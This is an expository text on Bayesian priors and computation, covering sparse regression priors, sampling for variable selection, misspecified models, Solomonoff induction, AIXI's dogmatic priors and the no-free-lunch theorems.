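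A weaker requirement is to do well on average over the signals. If 10 percent of patients are sick, always waiting has an expected utility of 9.2, compared with 10 for a doctor who always knows the truth. Guaranteeing more than 92 percent of the Bayes-optimal value is then intractable in general, under a stronger assumption that several cryptographic systems also depend on. If only 1 percent of patients are sick, the threshold rises to 99.2 percent. A more confident prior therefore leaves less to gain from the signal, but does not make the remaining gain easier to obtain.

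Sampling does work on average if the test has a limited number of possible results. The computer simulates the test many times for a sick patient and many times for a healthy one, then chooses the action that did best in the simulated cases whose result matches the real patient's. In the example with 10 percent sick, if the test has ten possible results, Liu's bound implies that about 8,200 simulations per state are enough to reach 95 percent of the Bayes-optimal value with 95 percent confidence. A test that returns thirty yes-or-no findings may have a billion possible results, which raises the bound to almost 600 billion simulations.

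These are again worst-case results, and Liu notes that particular tests may have likelihoods that are easy to compute. In QMR-DT, for example, Quickscore can calculate the likelihoods exactly when few findings are present. Whether this is possible depends on how the diseases produce their findings, not on the number of actions or the confidence of the prior.

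## Finding the few variables that matter in a regression

QMR-DT starts from expert knowledge about which diseases can cause which findings. Often nobody has that knowledge. A researcher may have measured 5,000 genes in 500 patients and want to know which few of them affect blood pressure. The usual tool is linear regression, which models each outcome as a weighted sum of the candidate variables plus random noise:

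y = Xβ + noise

Here y lists the n outcomes, X has a row for each observation and a column for each of the p variables, and β lists the unknown weights, called coefficients. When p is larger than n, infinitely many values of β usually fit the data perfectly. Their relative probabilities depend only on the prior, which in this problem also determines how hard the computation is.

### Two plants and three priors

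Suppose two plants each grow 4 cm more than usual. The first received additives A and C, and the second received B and C. Random variation in growth has a variance σ² of 1. Because there are three coefficients and only two observations, several explanations fit: C may add 4 cm while A and B do nothing, A and B may each add 4 cm while C does nothing, or all three may contribute.

Consider three priors, each of which treats the coefficients as independent, with mean 0 and variance 2:

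- The Gaussian prior is a bell curve with variance τ² = 2.
- The Laplace prior has height proportional to exp(−|β|/b), with b = 1. It has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the bell curve.
- The spike-and-slab prior makes each coefficient exactly zero with probability 0.8. Otherwise the coefficient comes from a bell curve with variance s² = 10.

With the Gaussian prior, the posterior is another bell curve, and its centre has a closed form:

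β̂ = (XᵀX + (σ²/τ²) I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

With the Laplace prior, people usually compute only the most probable value of β. The spike-and-slab prior requires a sum over every subset S of variables that might have non-zero coefficients. If q is the prior probability that a coefficient is non-zero, the posterior probability of a subset is

P(S | y) ∝ q^|S| (1 − q)^(p − |S|) × N(y; 0, σ²I + s²X_S X_Sᵀ)

where X_S contains only the columns in S, and N is the height of a bell curve with that covariance at the observed outcomes. For the plants, the subset containing only C has a posterior probability of 0.78. A with C and B with C have 0.08 each, and A with B has 0.04. Averaging the estimates over all eight subsets gives the last row of this table.

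| Prior and estimate | A | B | C | Squared error if C adds 4 and the others nothing | Squared error if A and B add 1.33 each and C adds 2.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2.29 | 5.55 | 0.22 |
| Laplace, most probable value | 0 | 0 | 3.50 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Spike-and-slab, mean | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 3.48 |

The Gaussian prior spreads the estimated effect over all three additives, while the other two priors assign nearly all of it to C. Both possible truths in the last two columns predict 4 cm of extra growth for both plants, so growing more plants with the same two mixtures would never distinguish them. In the coin example, 400 tosses almost eliminated the disagreement between two priors, but here the disagreement lasts until somebody tries a different mixture.

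Details of a prior can also matter unexpectedly. Increasing the slab's variance from 10 to 1,000 raises the posterior probability of "only C" from 0.78 to 0.97, although the change seems only to express more ignorance about the size of the effects. This happens because each extra variable now spreads the model's predictions over a much wider range, so the model assigns less probability to the outcomes that occurred. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner (2021), in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?*, give this kind of sensitivity as a reason for unease about Bayesian modelling. People can usually express their beliefs only roughly, and small inaccuracies may change the posterior a great deal.

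### The prior as a penalty

Many people who use these methods never mention a prior. They choose the β that minimises the squared error of the fit plus a penalty for large or numerous coefficients. If only the most probable β is wanted, the two approaches are the same. With Gaussian noise, the posterior is proportional to

exp(−‖y − Xβ‖² / 2σ²) × P(β)

where ‖y − Xβ‖² is the sum of squared errors. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² turns the search for the highest posterior into the search for the lowest value of

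‖y − Xβ‖² − 2σ² log P(β)

The second term is the penalty. For the Gaussian prior it equals (σ²/τ²) Σβⱼ², apart from a constant, which gives ridge regression. For the Laplace prior it is (2σ²/b) Σ|βⱼ|, which gives the lasso. A narrower prior or noisier data makes the penalty heavier. The lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero because its penalty rises at a constant rate from zero, so it leaves out any variable that doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty. The ridge penalty is almost flat near zero, so small coefficients add very little to it.

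A prior that can exclude variables leads to a penalty on how many of them are used. Yang, Wainwright and Jordan (2015), in *On the Computational Complexity of High-Dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection*, derive it for a relative of the spike-and-slab prior in which each extra variable multiplies a subset's prior probability by p^(−κ), and a number g sets the width of the slab. The most probable subset minimises

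(n/2) log[1 + g(1 − R²)] + λ|S|, with λ = ½ log(1 + g) + κ log p

where R² is the share of the variation in y that the subset explains. The formula for λ includes the effect seen with the plants, since a wider slab makes each variable more expensive. Some well-known rules for choosing variables have nearly the same form and differ mainly in λ. The table below gives λ for 500 observations and 1,000 candidate variables. The last column assumes that all the candidates are useless and that each is tested on its own.

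| Rule | λ | Useless variables expected to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Akaike information criterion (λ = 1) | 1 | 157 |
| Bayesian information criterion (λ = ½ log n) | 3.1 | 13 |
| High-dimensional version (λ = log p) | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Yang and colleagues' prior with g = p³ and κ = 1 | 17.3 | Almost none |

A statistician who picks the first rule has in effect picked a prior that gives each of the 1,000 candidates far too high a probability of mattering. The stricter rules, however, miss effects that are real but weak.

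The three penalties differ greatly in how hard they are to minimise. Ridge regression only requires solving a set of linear equations. The lasso cannot be solved this way, but its objective is convex, so it has no false minima and a computer can reach the lowest point by repeatedly moving downhill. The penalty on the number of variables is not convex, and minimising it is NP-hard in general. With 40 candidates there are about 10¹² subsets, and a computer that scores a million per second would take 13 days to try them all, or 36,000 years with 60 candidates.

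So the prior that most directly expresses the assumption that few variables matter is also the hardest to use. The lasso is popular partly because it gives sparse answers with much less computation, whether or not its users believe a Laplace prior is right for the coefficients.

### Where the equivalence stops

Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, warn against inferring a prior from a penalty, as if everyone who uses the lasso believed that the coefficients came from a Laplace distribution. Draws from that distribution are not sparse. None is exactly zero, and the largest tenth account for only about 60 percent of the sum of squares, compared with 44 percent for a Gaussian. They also cite a result about recovering a signal from far fewer measurements than unknowns, with little noise. If the signal comes from a Laplace distribution, the lasso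 does worse than ridge regression, even though the lasso estimate is the most probable value under the correct prior.

This can happen because the Bayes-optimal estimate under squared error is the posterior mean, which usually differs from the most probable value. The two coincide only for special priors. *A flexible empirical Bayes approach to multiple linear regression* points out that the Gaussian is one of them, since the posterior is then a bell curve. Suppose a single coefficient is measured once, and the result is 1 with a noise variance of 1. Under the Laplace prior with b = 1, the most probable value is 0, as it is for every measurement between −1 and 1, but the posterior mean is 0.50. Under the Gaussian prior with variance 2, Sosa and colleagues' formula gives 0.67 for both.

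The posterior mean is not always the better choice. Gribonval and Nikolova mention problems in which adding whole turns to an angle makes no difference. The posterior then has several equally good peaks, and the mean may fall between them, where it is useless as an estimate.

Like the most probable value, the posterior mean can be the solution of a penalised least-squares problem. Rémi Gribonval proved in 2011 that this holds under any prior when each unknown is measured directly with Gaussian noise. Unless the prior is Gaussian, the penalty differs from the one that comes from the logarithm of the prior. *Bayesian l₀-regularized Least Squares* (2017) notes that for a spike-and-slab prior the matching penalty is typically not convex.

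A simple case shows how this works. Suppose β is either −1 or 1, with equal prior probability, and a measurement y has noise variance t. The most probable value is always −1 or 1, but the posterior mean is tanh(y/t), a smooth curve between them. Now take any z between −1 and 1 and minimise

(z − y)²/2t + h(z) − z²/2t, with h(z) = ½[(1 + z) log(1 + z) + (1 − z) log(1 − z)]

The z² terms cancel, and the slope of what remains is arctanh(z) − y/t, which is zero exactly when z = tanh(y/t). The penalty h(z) − z²/2t therefore reproduces the posterior mean. But this penalty depends on t, so a more precise measuring instrument would require a different penalty even with the same prior on β.

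Kang Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, proved that if a prior is confined to a bounded region and does not put all its probability on a single point, no single penalty gives the posterior mean at two different noise levels. With a Gaussian prior, one penalty works at every level. Using a penalty meant for a different noise level may make little difference in practice. In the example above, using the penalty for a noise variance of 2 when the variance is 3 raises the mean squared error by 0.0026, compared with a prior variance of 1 for β.

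Gribonval and Nikolova also describe a result in the other direction. Under certain conditions, the most probable value is Bayes-optimal for the original prior, but with an unusual loss that depends on the prior and on how the data arise. The same penalised fit can therefore be the most probable value under one prior, the posterior mean under another, or the optimal estimate under the first prior with that unusual loss. We cannot tell which from the penalty alone, and we face a similar ambiguity when we try to infer people's beliefs and goals from their choices.

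### Searching the subsets at random

The most probable subset may itself have a low posterior probability, so a researcher may want the whole posterior, including the probability that each gene matters. With thousands of genes, nobody can list the subsets. The usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which wanders among them at random. Yang and colleagues analysed a version with these steps:

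1. Start with any subset.
2. With probability ½, pick one variable at random and propose to add it, or to remove it if it is already in the subset. Otherwise, propose to swap a variable in the subset for one outside it.
3. If the proposed subset has a higher posterior probability, move there. If not, move there with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posteriors.
4. Repeat from step 2.

After enough steps, the chain visits each subset roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The mixing time is the number of steps this takes from the worst possible start.

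Yang and colleagues first established when the data are good enough to identify the important variables. They assume that the square of every important coefficient is at least a constant times σ² log p / n, and that the other coefficients have little combined effect. They also assume that no small group of variables is close to redundant, that at most a constant times n / log p variables are important, and that the penalty λ is large enough. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the posterior probability of the true subset is at least 1 minus a constant divided by p.

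A Markov chain can be slow to find the true subset even when the posterior clearly favors it. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is pure noise and there are as many variables as observations. The true subset is empty, and the posterior correctly concentrates on it. With 100 variables and κ = 1, the full subset is 10²⁰⁰ times less probable than the empty one. But the full subset fits the data perfectly, as any 100 independent variables fit 100 observations. From there, the chain can only propose dropping one variable, which spoils the perfect fit, so it almost always rejects the move. Yang and colleagues conclude that the mixing time grows exponentially for at least half of all possible noise patterns.

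Their remedy is a prior that gives zero probability to any subset with more than s₀ variables. s₀ must exceed the true number of relevant variables by a certain factor but stay below a constant times n / log p. The redundancy condition must now hold for every group of up to s₀ variables. Either all the non-zero coefficients must be strong enough to detect, or the whole signal must be so weak that the empty subset is the most probable. Under these conditions, the mixing time is at most of order p × s₀² × n × log p, which is polynomial.

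The cap removes subsets that had almost no probability, so it hardly changes the posterior, but it stops the chain from getting trapped in them. If more than s₀ variables matter, though, the posterior will exclude the correct subset however much data there is. The counterexample matters less if the chain starts at the empty subset, which happens to be the correct answer there, but in a real problem nobody knows a safe starting point.

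The theorem does not cover signals of intermediate strength, and the simulations suggest that computation is hard for some of them. Yang and colleagues generated data sets with ten important variables among 1,000 or 5,000 and ran six chains on each. When the variables were independent, the chains always agreed within 20p steps. When neighbouring variables were correlated and the signals were of medium strength, the chains agreed in only 15 percent of the data sets with 5,000 variables and 500 observations. With 1,000 observations, the chains agreed in every data set, so more data made the computation easier.

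The effort can be worthwhile because the lasso, though convenient, can select the wrong variables. Another simulation had 300 observations and 80 variables, 20 of them important. One variable was a decoy, with a correlation of 0.056 with each of the others. Its correlations with the 20 important variables add up to about 1.1, and once that total exceeds 1, the lasso can wrongly select the decoy. Yang and colleagues report that the Bayesian method almost always chose the true subset and that the lasso usually didn't.

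*Dimension-free Mixing for High-dimensional Bayesian Variable Selection* (2021) presents an improved sampler that checks the posterior probabilities of neighbouring subsets before proposing a move. Under Yang and colleagues' assumptions, its mixing time does not depend on the number of variables, although each step requires more computation. Chains can still get stuck in practice. *Conjugate priors for Bayesian Variable Selection in exponential family Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes a common failure that occurs when the spike is a very narrow peak instead of an exact zero. Once the sampler has switched a variable off, it keeps drawing coefficients that are too small to switch it on again.

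### What the data allow and what computers can extract

Suppose that exactly five of 1,000 coefficients are non-zero, the variables are random and uncorrelated, and there is no noise. Six observations are enough to identify the five variables, because it is practically impossible for another set of five to fit all six outcomes exactly. But checking every set of five means going through 8 trillion of them. The lasso finds the answer quickly but needs a few dozen observations. Ridge regression is faster still, but with 100 observations its error is, on average, about 90 percent of the sum of the squared coefficients. Researchers call the range between six observations and a few dozen a statistical-computational gap, where the data determine the answer but no known fast method can find it.

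Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions*, point out that Yang and colleagues' guarantee for posterior sampling covers only very strong and very weak signals. When signals are very strong, a single subset of variables has nearly all the probability, and when they are very weak, the posterior differs little from the prior. The purpose of a posterior is to express uncertainty about which variables matter, so there is little need for one in either case. *Provably Efficient Posterior Sampling for Sparse Linear Regression via Measure Decomposition* (2024) gives a method for a wide range of signal strengths, but according to Kumar and colleagues, it requires the number of observations to be at least proportional to the number of variables.

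Kumar and colleagues found the first provably fast sampler that works for any signal strength with fewer observations than variables. It combines a non-Bayesian method with a Bayesian one:

1. Use the lasso or a similar method to find the variables whose effects clearly stand out from the noise.
2. Subtract the estimated contribution of those variables from the outcomes.
3. Treat the columns of X as if they were uncorrelated. The posterior probability of a subset then splits into one factor per variable, so a computer can draw a subset quickly.
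4. Accept or reject the draw with a probability that corrects for the approximation in step 3.

The third step uses the same kind of shortcut that made absent findings easy to handle in QMR-DT. This shortcut works here because, in a suitable random design, the variables in any small group are nearly uncorrelated with one another.

The guarantees below ignore constants and logarithmic factors. In them, k is the expected number of important variables, d is the number of candidates, and n is the number of observations.

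| Version | Observations needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| More economical with data | k³ | n² × d^1.5 |
| Faster | k⁵ | n × d |

With ten important variables among a million, the first version needs about 1,000 observations and 10¹⁵ steps. The second needs about 100,000 observations but only 10¹¹ steps. *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Models of Variable Selection* (2026) speeds up the first version by replacing the lasso in step 1. *High-Magnetization Sampling at Low Temperatures* (2026) returns to Markov chains and samples from the same posterior, starting from any point.

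Kumar and colleagues think that about k observations might be enough, but expect that reaching this limit would require fundamentally new techniques. Nobody has shown that the gap between k and k³ is unavoidable, whereas the trade-off between data and computation in Blanc and colleagues' artificial learning problem is certain if P ≠ NP. The guarantee also assumes that the coefficients are drawn from the same prior that the sampler uses, so a correct prior helps with the computation here too. Even then, the guarantee allows a small chance of data for which sampling is intractable.

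People with fewer observations or more awkward variables usually fall back on approximations without such guarantees, and these may change the prior unnoticed. In *Discovering Inductive Bias with Gibbs Priors*, Rendsburg, Kristiadi and colleagues (2022) propose treating an approximate posterior as exact and working out which prior would have produced it. Suppose β has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement y has noise variance 1. The exact posterior has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often understates uncertainty. If it gives the correct mean but a variance of only 1/4, exact inference would give the same result from a prior with mean y/3 and variance 1/3. This prior depends on the measurement, as if the learner had chosen it after seeing the data. Rendsburg and colleagues find that such dependence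 generally occurs, so they look for a single prior that best summarises the method's behaviour over many data sets.

### A regression in which Bayesian updating fails

In all of these results, the noise has the form the model assumes. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested what happens when it doesn't. Their learner considers 51 models. One uses no variables, one uses the first variable, one uses the first two, and so on up to the first 50. The prior favours models with fewer variables, and every model assumes the noise has the same variance for all observations.

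In the correct-model experiment, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise with variance 1/40. In the wrong-model experiment, each observation has a probability of one half of being all zeros, in both the variables and the outcome. Otherwise, it follows the same formula with a noise variance of 1/20. The average noise variance is still 1/40, and the true coefficients are still among the learner's hypotheses. Only the assumption of constant noise is wrong, and the all-zero observations lie exactly where the best hypothesis predicts.

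The Bayesian learner did very well with the correct model, but with the wrong one it put most of its posterior probability on models with far too many variables, predicted badly and underestimated its own errors. It recovered only after a very large number of observations, and it needed even more when it considered models with up to 100 variables. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover if there were no limit on the number of variables, though their experiments don't prove this. Some theorems show that a posterior concentrates on the best available hypothesis even when none is true, but they require stronger conditions than the theorems for correct models.

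The failure occurs because Bayesian updating implicitly optimises log loss, and a mixture of complicated models can have a low log loss even though its predictions have a high squared error. At the easy observations, where every variable is zero, complicated models with very different coefficients make almost the same prediction, but their predictions differ elsewhere. The mixture's predictive distribution is therefore narrower at the easy observations than at the others. This matches the real pattern of noise better than any single model in the hypothesis space can, which gives the mixture its low log loss.

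Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ likelihood^η × prior

Ordinary Bayesian inference has η = 1, and with η = 0 the posterior stays equal to the prior. With η = 0.4, a hundred observations count as forty. In ridge regression with a known noise variance, this remedy amounts to a heavier penalty, with the weight divided by η. For the two plants, η = 0.4 would raise the weight from 0.5 to 1.25 and lower the estimate for C from 2.29 to 1.88.

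To choose η, the SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values between 1 and 1/256, going through the observations in order for each one. Before updating on each observation, it computes every hypothesis's log loss on the actual outcome and averages these losses over the current posterior. It then picks the η with the lowest total. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would first average the predictions and then compute the loss of the mixture. The two totals are close when the probable hypotheses agree, but the SafeBayes total excludes the benefit of mixing hypotheses that disagree. Choosing η by the ordinary calculation tends to give a value near 1 and doesn't solve the problem.

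SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations in the wrong-model experiment as in the correct-model experiment to reach the same accuracy, as expected when half of them contain almost no information. With the correct model, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference. Several non-Bayesian methods, including the Akaike criterion and cross-validation, also had serious problems with these data.

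Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and say that it remains to be seen how often real data cause such trouble. Their theoretical guarantee for SafeBayes also requires strong conditions and applies to an average of successive posteriors instead of the final one. A deeper difficulty is that the remedy depends on the goal. They say that standard Bayesian inference is fine for someone who cares about log loss, and that only those who want accurate predictions under squared error or a reliable estimate of their own accuracy need the learning rate. If the model were correct, a learner could compute one posterior and use it for any loss.

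Bruinsma and colleagues object that the method obscures what the likelihood means and loses the arguments that justified Bayes' rule. They prefer to treat a Bayesian analysis as a way to work out what a set of assumptions implies, and to revise the assumptions if the implications look wrong. They acknowledge the danger of using the same data both to choose a model and to support it. Checking the assumptions would be easy in Grünwald and van Ommen's example, because ten observations would typically include about five identical ones. It would be harder in the variations where the easy observations are only close to zero.

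## Predicting any computable sequence

Grünwald and van Ommen's learner failed because none of the hypotheses it considered was true. The prior Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 guards against this by covering every pattern a computer program could generate, so nobody has to guess in advance which patterns to include. Some researchers have called it a solution to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past.

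### Programs as hypotheses

A learner watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each one, states a probability that it will be a 1. Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that has unlimited memory and can imitate any other computer. Each program p is itself a string of bits, with length ℓ(p). Suppose someone feeds the machine a program made of coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out p is 2^(−ℓ(p)). The universal prior gives a sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

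M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p that make the machine print x

The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which x is complete. The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If the data are a thousand 1s, a program that prints 1s forever might need 30 bits, so it adds 2⁻³⁰ to the sum. A program that lists all thousand bits needs more than a thousand, so it adds less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The learner therefore expects another 1. The hypotheses also include random sources, because a program can turn the coin flips that follow it into biased tosses. One such source is the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, which the learner with the box of ten coins could never discover.

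The guarantee is the log-loss bound from the number game, with 2^(−length) as the prior weight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) states it for any rival that a program can describe. On every sequence, the learner's total log loss exceeds the rival's by at most the length of the program that makes the machine imitate the rival. If a 30-bit program generates the data deterministically, the learner loses at most 30 bits in total. Each time the learner considers the wrong bit more likely, it gives the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2 and so loses at least 1 bit. It can therefore make at most 30 wrong predictions, even on an infinite sequence.

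### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computer can carry out this method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published the reason in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. As Sterkenburg presents the argument, we might ask two things of a universal learner. It should eventually predict well on every computable sequence, and a computer should be able to work out its predictions. No learner can do both. Take any learner whose predictions are computable, and build a sequence against it as follows:

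1. Compute the probability the learner gives to a 1 as the next bit.
2. If that probability is above 1/2, write a 0. Otherwise, write a 1.
3. Show the learner the new bit and go back to step 1.

Every step is a computation, so the sequence is computable. But the learner gives each bit of it a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least 1 bit per step, which is no better than random guessing.

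The procedure produces 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on against the coin learner with the flat Beta(1,1) prior. The learner gives these bits the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. It can't detect the alternation because all its hypotheses treat the tosses as independent. If someone added "the bits alternate" to the hypothesis space, the procedure would produce a different sequence that defeats the enlarged learner. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend Solomonoff's approach in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, but they concede that adding such hypotheses systematically makes the computation far longer and that the same procedure can still defeat the learner.

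No computer can make predictions from a prior general enough to succeed on every computable sequence, however long it runs. This obstacle is more serious than NP-hardness, because a computer could in principle finish adding up the 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of diseases in QMR-DT, given enough time.

### Approaching a probability from below

Solomonoff keeps the first requirement and weakens the second, as does Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous in 1971. A computer can list all programs, but no general method can determine which of them will print forever. They therefore include the programs that stop printing. The probabilities of a 0 and a 1 may then add up to less than 1, and the missing probability belongs to programs that print nothing more. Mathematicians call such an assignment of probabilities a semi-measure.

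A computer can approximate M(x) by running all the programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) whenever a program p prints x. The total never falls and converges to M(x), so M is semi-computable, though we can't tell how close the total is at any moment. This avoids Putnam's argument in one respect, because a mixture of all semi-computable semi-measures can itself be semi-computable, whereas a mixture of all computable probability distributions is not computable.

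Predictions, however, require the ratio M(x1) / M(x), which may go up or down because both totals rise as the computer works. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the predictions are not even semi-computable. Suppose a computer could approach each one from below. We could then show the learner 1s until the computed lower bound for another 1 passes 1/2, which must happen eventually because the learner succeeds on an endless run of 1s. We would then write a 0, return to 1s until the bound passes 1/2 again, write another 0, and so on. This sequence is computable, yet the learner gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2.

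Sterkenburg doubts that the weaker requirement gains much. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the resulting learner is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule does, nobody can carry out the method. Someone willing to give up computability could instead use the plain mixture of computable distributions, which makes a more natural assumption about the world. He concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

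Ebtekar and colleagues regard Solomonoff's learner as an ideal for unlimited computing power that we can measure real systems against. Such an ideal is a useful guide only if some methods approximate it better than others. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation if we choose a suitable machine and running-time limit.

### The choice of machine

Programs that are short on one machine may be long on another, so M depends on the machine, but the difference is bounded. If a compiler of c bits lets machine U run machine V's programs, then M on U is at least 2^(−c) times M on V for every sequence, and a learner using U loses at most c bits more in total than one using V. Since c does not grow with the data, theorists often treat it as negligible.

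It is not negligible when trials are few. A compiler of 1,000 bits takes up only 125 characters, but it allows the following differences:

| Observations | Total loss from always guessing 50–50 | Excess loss per observation that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 bits | 50 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 1 bit |
| 100,000 | 100,000 bits | 0.01 bits |

For twenty observations, the bound allows an excess fifty times as large as the whole loss of someone who ignores the data.

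Two learners can disagree sharply after a few symbols even when the compilers are short. Take any universal machine U and build two others from it. If a program begins with ten 0s, both new machines run the rest of it on U. Otherwise, machine A prints 1s forever, while machine B prints three 1s and then 0s forever. Both machines are universal, and a learner using either one has a total loss at most ten bits greater than that of a learner using U. After three 1s, the learner using machine A gives another 1 a probability above 0.999, and the learner using machine B gives it a probability below 0.001. The choice of machine can therefore lead to more disagreement than the choice between the flat and humped Beta priors did after three heads, although the universal prior was meant to make such a choice unnecessary.

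One reply is to accept only conclusions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world (2026)* takes this approach, with the example that after enough 1s the learner will expect another. But machines A and B show that no such conclusion exists about the fourth bit given the first three, so the reply defends the theory for long sequences but doesn't resolve the problem for learning from few trials.

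We could also average the priors of all universal machines. Young proves that every such average is the universal prior of some machine, and that every universal prior is such an average. Averaging therefore leaves the set of available priors unchanged, and we have to choose weights for the machines instead of choosing one machine.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept the dependence but interpret it differently. They let the machine consult everything the learner already knows, which they call the learner's information vantage point. Printing the text of *Hamlet* takes a long program, but a short one is enough if the machine can look up a copy. They prove that, up to a constant, another predictor can do better than the learner only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information. On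 this account, the universal prior represents what the learner knows at the start, so two learners with different knowledge should have different priors. The theorem guarantees only that no method available to the learner would do much better. The learner's predictions may still be inaccurate, and the constant again depends on the machine.

### Agents that never explore

A bad universal prior is more dangerous for an agent, whose actions affect what it observes. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, combines a universal prior over computable environments with the rule of always taking the action that has the highest expected future reward. For AIXI, no constant limits the damage that a bad machine can do, as Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show with what they call a dogmatic prior. They scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and proceed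 as follows:

1. Choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing.
2. Describe an environment that behaves like the original universal mixture while the agent follows this policy, but pays 0 forever after the first deviation. They call this outcome "hell".
3. Make a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε.

Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior is as universal as the old one. While the agent follows the policy, the two components predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent stays 99 percent sure that deviating leads to hell, and the expected value of deviating is at most 0.0099. The agent will follow the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.01, even if another action would lead to the maximum reward.

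The agent is in the same trap as the doctor whose pessimistic prior ruled out ever trying the new treatment, even though the agent's prior covers every computable possibility. In a bandit problem, AIXI may stay forever with any arm that gives some reward. In a prediction task with a reward for each correct bit, it may follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids the trap, because hell would affect only later rewards.

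Leike and Hutter also undermine earlier arguments that AIXI is optimal. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Statisticians call this property admissibility. But every policy has it. If policies A and B act differently in some situation, a computable environment can lead up to that situation and then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as A does and 0 to any other. A does better in that environment, so B does not do at least as well as A in every environment.

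Another argument for AIXI used Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same machine, but its score can be close to the minimum if they use different ones. Leike and Hutter show this by putting nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives a score close to the maximum. The choice of machine can therefore reverse the measure's ranking of agents.

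Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so the problem can't yet be solved by requiring one. In 2010, Markus Müller considered a process in which universal machines simulate one another at random, more often when the compiler is short, and found that it has no stable distribution over the machines. Hutter had suggested allowing only machines with short compilers to and from some reference machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone must still choose the reference machine. Judging by their figures, this restriction might not even exclude dogmatic priors. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with about seven extra bits, and the compiler in the other direction is short if the policy is simple.

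Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that is forced to explore. Its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whichever machine defines its prior, but to achieve this it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### No free lunch

The dependence on a machine is one instance of a general limit. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that in a yes-or-no task, if every way of labelling the examples is equally likely, every learner labels about half of the unseen examples correctly on average. This is the best known of the no-free-lunch theorems.

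Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values at 0. An equal prior on all functions therefore doesn't help predict the value at 0, just as it didn't help in the number game.

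Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits and gives 9, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19. Under standard learning theory, we should choose a small family of functions, so that a good fit is unlikely to be luck. The straight lines and the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x² each form a family of 361 functions, so the theory gives no reason to prefer either, although most people find the cubics contrived.

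Past success with simple rules cannot alone justify favouring them on the next problem, because a series of learning problems is one large learning problem, to which the same counting applies. However many problems have been solved, every possible function is still equally common as the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about evolution. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a random function from numbers to numbers. Each day, only the creatures whose function gives the right answer survive. If all functions are equally common at birth, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. To do better, the initial population must already favour some functions, as a prior does.

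*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use the no free lunch theorem to argue that no general-purpose learning algorithm exists. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reject this argument in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, because real data look nothing like a random draw from all possible data. They measure the difference using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. At most one string in about 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself, but real data sets usually compress a great deal.

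Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. Image-recognition networks generalised well when trained on tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, that had been arranged as images. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Part of this preference exists before training. GPT-2 networks with random parameters produced simple sequences of ten symbols, such as one symbol repeated, far more often than irregular ones.

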